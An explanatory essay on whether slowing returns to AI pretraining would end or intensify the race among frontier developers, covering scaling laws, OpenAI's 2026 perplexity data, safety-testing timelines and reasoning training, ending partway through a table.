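# Would a slowdown in AI scaling end the AI race or intensify it?

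## What is racing in AI, and what counts as a scaling slowdown?

The AI race is the competition among a few companies, and the states behind them, to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems first. The competitors have long relied on scaling, which means improving models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. From late 2024, news reports said that scaling was producing smaller improvements than before. Competitors might respond to such news by giving up, switching to another method, or racing harder, and it is not obvious which.

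The slowdown in those reports is over, but it offers lessons and could return. In November, Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) cited OpenAI's own measurements as evidence that pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, was still improving.

### Who is racing, and for what

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) follows seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) covers nine companies, including Alibaba of China and Mistral of France. The index is a report card from a nonprofit that has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk.

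Governments take part mainly by backing AI developers rather than building AI themselves. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace, while President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage.

The prize of a race is what the winner gains over the loser. For companies, it is mostly money. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, wrote that $7 trillion was at stake and reported that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. For states, the prize is position and security. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, roughly one that the loser could never undo. The paper argues that officials who believed this was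 possible might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

### How to tell whether a race is speeding up

Spending is the easiest sign of racing to count. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together put more than $210 billion into capital expenditure (data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment) in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put the year's total at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. These sums measure racing only roughly, because some of the equipment serves ordinary cloud customers rather than training the next model, and because they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power.

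The number of competitors is another measure, but a weak one on its own, because a company two years behind puts little pressure on the leader. How long each leader stays in front is also useful. Epoch AI, a research group that combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability index, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so the true leads are probably somewhat longer.

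A seven-week lead is worth little by itself. Companies that spend this much must expect either that a lead will last once a company passes some later threshold, or that the market is large enough for several of them to profit.

Release dates support the same conclusion. By Segreto's count, the average gap between flagship releases across the seven developers was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. This is one person's count, and which models are flagships is a matter of judgement. More developers releasing models could explain at most part of the drop, because the average time between releases per developer also fell, from about 106 days in 2025 (24 releases in total) to about 55 in the first half of 2026 (23 releases).

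Racing can also mean cutting safety work short. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got one week. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers still described having days where they had once had weeks.

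The decline is uneven. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model drafted and the blogger miclchen spot-checked, lists three weeks of work on GPT-5 by the evaluator METR in 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 for the UK's AI Security Institute in early 2026. According to the same list, OpenAI disclosed that it began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch, but not how long they had the model, which makes GPT-4 a shaky baseline.

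The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, but anyone can check this by comparing the old commitments with the new ones.

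Of these measures, those about safety come closest to what people mean by a race. Spending and the number of releases would rise in any booming market. Shorter testing is harder to explain by demand alone, although smaller and more frequent updates might account for part of it.

### Why scaling gets expensive even when it works

In pretraining, a model reads a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers score the result by log-perplexity, the model's average error per token on text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The error is 0.69 if the probability is one half and 1.39 if it is one quarter. Averaging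 the errors over all the tokens gives the score.

A scaling law is an observed regularity that links this error to the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation that went into training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion, and found that the error followed a power law:

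$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.050$$

Here L is the error, C is the training computation, and C_c is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Because the exponent is small, a small reduction in error requires a large increase in computation. To cut the error by 10%, a developer must increase the computation by a factor of 0.9 raised to the power −1/0.05, or 0.9 to the power −20, which is about 8.2. The next 10% cut takes another factor of 8.2. The table starts from an illustrative error of 3.00 and cost of $10 million, and holds the price of computation fixed.

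| Training run | Error | Computation, relative to the first run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1 | $10 million |
| 2 | 2.70 | 8.2 | $82 million |
| 3 | 2.43 | 68 | $677 million |
| 4 | 2.19 | 556 | $5.6 billion |
| 5 | 1.97 | 4,577 | $46 billion |

Each row improves on the last by the same percentage and takes about eight times as much computation. Improving by the same number of points takes a larger multiple each time. Going from 3.00 to 2.70 multiplies the computation by 8.2, and going down another 0.30, to 2.40, multiplies it by another 10.5.

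Nothing has gone wrong anywhere in that table. The law holds perfectly in every row. So a report that a new model cost eight times as much as the old one and came out only modestly better is, taken alone, no evidence of a slowdown. Diminishing returns to money were there from the start, and it is easy to mistake them for news. (Cheaper chips and more efficient training methods lower the real bill, which is partly how developers have kept going.)

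The law also has limits. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the upper end of their data, but wrote that performance must flatten out at some point before the error reaches zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) builds this in by adding a floor:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

More computation reduces only the part of the error above the floor, L∞. Different experiments also give different slopes, so the textbook treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Researchers fitted the curve to completed training runs, and the next run may depart from it.

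Developers can also use computation after pretraining. They can apply reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct answers by working through problems at length. They can also use more inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question, so that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

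### Four kinds of bad news

A scaling slowdown means that each further multiplication of training computation brings less improvement than before. In the example, multiplying computation by 8.2 would bring a cut of 5% instead of 10%. Progress also slows when developers can't pay for the next multiplication or can't get the chips for it. People tend to report all of this as "scaling is hitting a wall", a phrase that covers at least four situations.

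In the strict sense, a scaling slowdown means that error falls less than the scaling law predicts as training computation grows. This is hard for outsiders to detect because testing the law requires both the error and the training computation for each model. Even OpenAI's November 2026 chart plots error against dates. Raschka welcomed the chart but asked for a version with training computation on the horizontal axis.

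A model's error may keep falling without the model becoming more useful. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts held-out text, which is not what people buy models for. Raschka finds that the two have moved together surprisingly well, but nothing guarantees it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated how larger computing budgets would improve AI-written computer programs. Raising spending from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%, but $1 billion would bring it only to about 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. By the time CSET published these figures, the best actual results had already beaten them, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models. CSET also said that a small improvement may be enough to unlock a valuable or dangerous ability.

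Scaling may slow even if the scaling law still holds, because developers may run short of data, power, chips or money. Data can be a limit because it has to grow with model size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. An older analysis from CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the computation of a landmark model from 2012, or more than fivefold growth a year. It predicted that expense, limited chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors would soon end growth at that rate. The warning about the rate was reasonable, but the analysis has proved less accurate about how much money companies would find.

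Still, there were some signs of strain in late 2026. Fitzgerald reported that Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because of late deliveries of outside capacity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that four of the five largest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash their operations brought in.

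Finally, every known approach may slow at once, with pretraining, reasoning training and inference compute all yielding smaller gains. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress slows or plateaus before 2030, and equally plausible that it continues or accelerates. Unlike the other cases, a general stall leaves developers no related method with proven returns to move to, which matters a great deal for competition.

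The cases also differ in which companies they hurt. A flattening error curve may affect only one company, perhaps because of its own engineering, while its rivals continue to progress. A chip shortage affects everyone, but it does less harm to companies that signed supply contracts early.

### Exit, redirection and intensification

Competitors can respond to bad news in three ways. Exit means giving up the goal. Redirection means dropping or reducing one approach and pursuing the same goal by another. Intensification means spending more, moving faster or accepting more risk than before the news.

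OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of redirection. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor because it had focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Someone who watched only the size of training runs might have thought OpenAI was pulling back.

Each response would affect the measures above differently. Exit lowers the number of competitors. Redirection may leave total spending unchanged but alter what the money buys, so it is the easiest to miss. Intensification should appear as higher budgets, releases closer together and shorter tests. These responses can also occur together. One company's exit does not end a race and may encourage the companies that remain, and a company can change its method and double its budget in the same quarter. Economic models of research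 races describe the conditions that make each response likely.

### Why the answer matters for safety

A race is dangerous mainly because competitors cut back on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company reduces its safety testing to release sooner, which puts pressure on the others to match it. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, while holding roughly the same positions as before. In its founding charter, OpenAI voiced concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Armstrong and colleagues showed in a 2016 model, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes up, how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful.

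Whether slower technical progress improves safety depends on how competitors respond. If they leave the race or ease off, safety researchers get more time. If they redirect their efforts, researchers may get no extra time and will have to study a new kind of system whose failures they know less well. If they compete harder, the slowdown could reduce the time anyone spends on testing.

An experiment gives some reason to worry about this last case. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and tested whether their choices depended on the level of risk, their own taste for risk or the state of the competition. It found that falling behind drove people towards the unsafe option. A laboratory game is very different from a company with a board and a legal department. But scaling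 problems rarely affect all competitors equally, and a slowdown that stalls one competitor's method but not another's puts one of them behind.

Quitting the race also has a drawback, because the first company to leave may be the one that took the risks most seriously, and the others then keep racing.

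## Did the returns to pretraining fall between 2024 and 2026?

Talk of AI scaling hitting a wall began in one week of November 2024. On 9 November The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI employees thought Orion handled language better but was not reliably better at tasks such as coding. On 11 November Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival, Safe Superintelligence, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. On 13 November Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's hopes and that the timetable for Anthropic's largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, had slipped.

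The comparison with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was weaker evidence of falling returns than it sounded. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4 took nearly 70 times the training computation of GPT-3, while Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, later put Orion at roughly ten times GPT-4. With the 2020 scaling law's exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase should cut the error by about 19% and a tenfold increase by about 11%, so the law predicted a smaller improvement for Orion. The reports of disappointment inside the companies were stronger evidence, since the staff knew how much computation had been used. But Orion could have reached its predicted error and still written worse code than they wanted.

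Sutskever gave his reasons that December at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because there is only one internet, and concluded that pretraining in its familiar form would end. He was forecasting that data would run out, which is compatible with a scaling law that holds until then.

Three technology executives quickly denied that there was a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in a podcast interview that scaling would probably continue, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told investors that pretraining scaling was intact. All three had a large financial interest in being right. Sutskever had an interest too, as his new company had just raised $1 billion to pursue its own approach. Neither side published measurements.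 Altman's remark was also ambiguous, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months earlier, and AI could keep improving by that route whatever happened to pretraining.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as evidence

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Altman called it giant and expensive and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and announced within two months that it would stop offering them the model. Karpathy found that everything was a little better, in ways that were hard to point to.

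This was better evidence that scaling was no longer worth the money than that it had stopped working, which is what many people took it to prove. Customers will not pay 30 times as much for a model that is slightly better at everything, particularly when a smaller model with reasoning training beats it at mathematics and code. That would have been true even if GPT-4.5's error had exactly matched the scaling law's prediction, which outsiders could not check.

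GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described a significant leap in intelligence over all the company's earlier models. The reception was cooler. Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* that month, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

GPT-5 was almost useless as a test of pretraining. It had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, so its launch could not show what a much larger training run would have achieved. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* also judged that GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pretrained model, and added that pretraining seemed to be delivering weaker returns than in the past.

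In November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini work, wrote that the step from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any the company had seen, and credited improvements in both pretraining and the later stages of training. That month, Sutskever said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would by itself transform what models could do.

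### The numbers OpenAI released in November 2026

Two years after the first reports, OpenAI published actual measurements. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the log-perplexity of the company's pretrained models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He conceded that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he wanted to promote log-perplexity as a shared measure for agreements on pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development.

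OpenAI ran 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on one fixed set of text from its internal source code that it held out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on the release, lists the main values. Raising e to the power of minus the log-perplexity converts each value into something easier to picture, the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean of those probabilities).

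| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Current models | below 0.80 | above 45% |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

In this column, only ten percentage points separate the first ChatGPT from the model that, by Pachocki's account, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Small differences on this scale clearly matter, and nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

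*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluator METR, fits two joined straight lines to models' log-perplexity by release date. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

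Even the slow line overstates progress in the middle of the period. It falls by 0.022 a year, or roughly 0.07 in total over a little more than three years, which is less than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score nearly the same. The exception is GPT-4.5, which was released between them and scores about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

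That exception, GPT-4.5, is the most useful point on the chart because it was the only much larger pretrained model OpenAI released in those years. Its error was well below that of the models around it, so it was clearly a better pretrained model, despite its disappointing launch in early 2025. Without OpenAI's figures for training computation, we can't tell whether the error fell by as much as the scaling law predicts.

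### How far to trust the curve

One possible source of distortion in the chart is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose a new tokenizer splits the same file into 10% fewer, longer tokens. A model that predicts the file exactly as well as before has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its score worsens from 0.91 to 1.01. An uncorrected change in this direction would hide real progress during the flat stretch after GPT-4. It would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

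Another worry is the test set, which OpenAI admits is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, which Don't Worry About the Vase doubts but does not rule out. The test set is also entirely code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the mundane decisions that still improve pretraining, and a company that raised that share could lower its error on code faster than its error on everything else. OpenAI shifted heavily towards coding products over these years, so some of the 2026 drop may reflect a better fit to this test.

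METR has since become less precise about the size of the acceleration. Its estimate now runs from four to ten times the earlier rate, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steep part of the trend covers only about nine months of releases, but even a fourfold increase is a large change.

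It is harder to explain why nothing similar shows up in what the models can do. METR expected a sudden improvement in pretrained models to appear at least partly in broad capability scores, yet neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own has a break in early 2026. Three METR researchers offered a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note in December. Models also differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, and both indices let models use output tokens freely. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from that skill before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, the combined score could rise smoothly. This would fit the case of GPT-4o and o3, which *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes as having roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

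It also explains how the public could miss the stall in pretraining, since gains from reasoning training hid it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, during OpenAI's flattest years for pretraining.

### A stalled company or a failing law

OpenAI's curve flattened over time, but this can happen without a scaling slowdown in the strict sense. If a company keeps training models of similar size, its curve will be flat over time even if the scaling law still holds.

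The simplest account of what happened comes from gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. gw's explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed its problems, and then applied two years of accumulated research to computing power it had not been able to use properly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and METR's line bends at almost exactly that point. The timing of later releases also fits. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, and gw counts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough for a couple of overlapping runs at increasing scale. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, only that any alternative should improve on it.

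Delayed ordinary work looks like a better explanation for the break of early 2026 than AI systems starting to speed up pretraining research, though that may be contributing. Pachocki, who would know better than most, writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he does not think it has already happened.

Anthropic's data strengthen the case. Kaplan (2026) released the company's pretraining curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. (Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper.) Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The companies measure loss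 on different datasets, so the two curves can't show which has the better model, but their shapes are still informative. If the scaling law had broken down for everyone in 2024, Anthropic's curve should have levelled off too.

Improvement in capability scores also sped up at different times at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separated the Epoch index by developer and found that the rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 for OpenAI's models, but only in late 2025 for Anthropic's. The apparent industry-wide trend mostly reflected whichever company was ahead at the time.

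The slowdown of 2024 and 2025 was mainly a stall in OpenAI's pretraining, which lasted from GPT-4 in March 2023 until early 2026, interrupted by GPT-4.5. The evidence for a general fall in returns to computation is weak. But GPT-4.5 exposed a second problem that probably did affect every developer. At 2025 prices, spending on the next tenfold increase in pretraining produced less of what customers wanted than spending the same money on reasoning training. A company in that position could reasonably stop scaling pretraining for a while even if the scaling laws still held, and its competitors would see a slowdown either way.

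This reading could be wrong. The chart Raschka asked for, of error against training computation, would mostly settle the question. If GPT-4.5 and the 2026 models lie on the line through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, after allowing for better methods, returns did not fall, while errors above that line would support the sceptics of 2024.

### What drives the gains

Allowing for better methods is hard, because pretraining improves through data and technique as well as size. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of data and technique. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models, pairing recipes and data from different years, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not compare prediction error because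 the models had learned from different text.

Moving from 2019 to 2025 data cut the computation a model needed to reach a given score by a factor of about 12, while the move to a 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so multiplying them gives a fair estimate of the total, about a 44-fold gain in efficiency over six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

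The 2019 collection held only about nine billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later collections draw on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers trained software to predict which pages would help a model learn. The value of training data depends on much more than the amount of text, which somewhat weakens Sutskever's point that there is only one internet.

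The 12-to-3.7 split cannot safely be applied to frontier models. The experiment's largest runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, about a two-millionth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Patel and Han think careful selection of training text matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while a large model can absorb mediocre text without much harm. They also think the split understates the value of model research, whose main achievement has been to make enormous training runs possible. At large scale, calculations become unstable, memory runs out and training becomes impossibly slow. Much of the work on recipes aims to raise the scale at which these problems occur, and an experiment on small models cannot measure that benefit. OpenAI's lost years seem to have resulted from roughly this kind of scaling problem.

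The finding makes a shortage of data more worrying. If data have been the main source of efficiency, and developers cannot extend them with synthetic text (text that models write for use in training), the main driver of pretraining gains would stall. Selecting the best text from a fixed supply brings only limited gains. Patel and Han cite evidence that filtering hard and then repeating the remaining text dozens of times works worse than using a larger, poorer collection. They did not test synthetic data, which the big developers already use widely, and say they have no active reason to expect it to fail.

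### Limits that may still lie ahead

Growth in training computation could slow even if growth in data does not. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that training computation would grow more slowly because each larger generation of infrastructure takes longer to build. Developers prefer to see what one expansion earns before they commit to a much bigger one. They can add servers to an existing building quickly, but new power plants and chip factories take years to build.

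For example, if a tenfold increase in computation takes 18 months from decision to use, computation grows 4.6-fold a year, but if it takes 30 months, computation grows only 2.5-fold a year. With the 2020 exponent, the annual cut in error shrinks from about 7% to about 4.5%, even though each operation is as productive as before. This kind of slowdown is also the easiest to see coming, because construction sites and chip orders are hard to hide. The argument has merit, but it assumes that companies wait for results before ordering the next round, and their spending in 2026 suggests that they are now willing to order before the results are in.

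The error has a floor below which it cannot fall. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki's post lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of the measure. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the removable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 15% and take far less compute. Whatever the floor, the error cannot keep falling at the present rate of 0.156 a year for more than about five years, because it would reach zero.

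Some sceptics have stopped arguing about pretraining. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checks forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete against figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious criticism of benchmarks, but it has little bearing on whether the returns to pretraining have fallen.

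### What people could have known at the time

By the end of 2025, public evidence suggested that OpenAI had stepped back from scaling pretraining, at least for a time. GPT-4.5's price was public, Epoch AI had argued that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, and Google was saying openly that pretraining still produced gains. Few people described the situation this way, perhaps because trouble with OpenAI's training runs was a smaller story than the end of scaling.

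None of this evidence was available in November 2024. Investors and governments had anonymous accounts of disappointing results, and denials from executives with a financial stake in their companies. OpenAI could see its own loss curve but not its rivals'. Anthropic knew that its own loss was still falling, which gave it a private reason to doubt that scaling had stopped working. Competitors therefore interpreted the same headlines differently, and those whose own training runs were going well had the least reason to slow down.

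## How did reasoning training and inference compute make up for slower pretraining gains?

OpenAI had found another way to improve its models before reports appeared that pretraining gains were slowing. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, an exam used to select the US mathematics olympiad team, OpenAI reported an average score of 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for a fuller version of o1. The two models have almost the same pretraining loss, so the improvement came from reasoning training and far more computation on each question.

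### How reasoning training works

OpenAI has disclosed only that it uses reinforcement learning to make these models produce a long chain of thought before answering. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI further trained its existing pretrained models on automatically graded problems and high-quality data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publicly described its method when it released R1 in January 2025, and academic work has since filled in many details.

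Training starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers software can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem several times. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 16 attempts per problem. Software grades every attempt, and the training algorithm compares each grade with the average for that problem:

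$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r is the grade (say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), std is the standard deviation of the grades, and A is the attempt's "advantage". Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with a limit on the size of each update. Training repeats this cycle thousands of times.

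If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model.

A model can learn to reason without being shown how. Attempts in which it happens to check a step, or abandon a bad approach and start again, are right more often, so training makes those habits more common. DeepSeek demonstrated this by training R1-Zero without first giving it worked examples to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, while its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Answers can grow too long, and Khatri and colleagues had to cut off the reasoning at about 12,000 tokens in most of their runs to keep training stable and efficient.

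### Why longer working helps

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces, so it has very little computation to solve a problem if it must answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more and lets it build on or correct earlier steps. A developer can also collect many separate answers and pick one. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% by using a scoring program to choose among 1,000.

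OpenAI's charts for o1 showed that multiplying computation by a given factor raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points each time.

For example, suppose a model solves four problems on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of attempts, respectively. The chance of solving a problem at least once in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the success rate on one attempt. The expected number of problems solved is the sum of the four chances.

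| Attempts per problem | Expected number solved, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.63 |
| 100,000 | 4.00 |

In the middle of the table, making ten times as many attempts solves about one more problem, because it brings the next level of difficulty within reach. The curve flattens once the problems run out. Real benchmarks follow this pattern if their problems' difficulty is spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. The example also assumes that someone can recognise a right answer among thousands of wrong ones, which is easy for a program with tests but hard for a business plan. One long chain of reasoning differs from many independent attempts, but harder problems still take multiples of the effort.

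The gain from each tenfold increase in inference compute varies widely. Toby Ord estimated that 100 times as much inference compute typically took a reasoning model from about 20% to 80% on AIME-style problems, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. A preview of o3, o1's successor, gained much less on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. It scored 75.7% at a cost first estimated at about $20 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, or about five points for each tenfold increase, though it had already solved most of the puzzles at the lower setting.

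Ord also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. On a mock AIME, reasoning training added about 4 percentage points at equal answer length, and longer answers added another 45. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the gains were 9 and 15 points. The two effects are hard to separate completely, since the earlier model could not have made good use of so many extra tokens. At least in that first generation, reasoning training mostly made longer thinking worth the extra compute.

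### What o1, R1 and o3 achieved, and what they cost

The developers' own figures show how quickly AIME scores rose, and how little they had to do with price.

| Model | Full release | AIME 2024, one attempt | Launch price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 74% | $60 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 79.8% | $2.19 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91.6% | $40 |

DeepSeek also spent little on reasoning training. Khatri and colleagues note that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours on H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export controls. That was only 3.75% of the computation DeepSeek had used for pretraining. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning its pretrained model into R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining that model had cost about $5.6 million on the same assumption, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

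o3 was the product of more of the same. OpenAI described increasing both training computation and inference-time reasoning by a further order of magnitude, and reported that reinforcement learning followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, its score rose to 69% from o1's 49%. The improvement therefore extended beyond competition mathematics, though still to work that software can grade.

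### The same pretraining loss and very different abilities

The clearest evidence that these methods made up for stalled pretraining came two years later, when Kaplan compared OpenAI's pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the values.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
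| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

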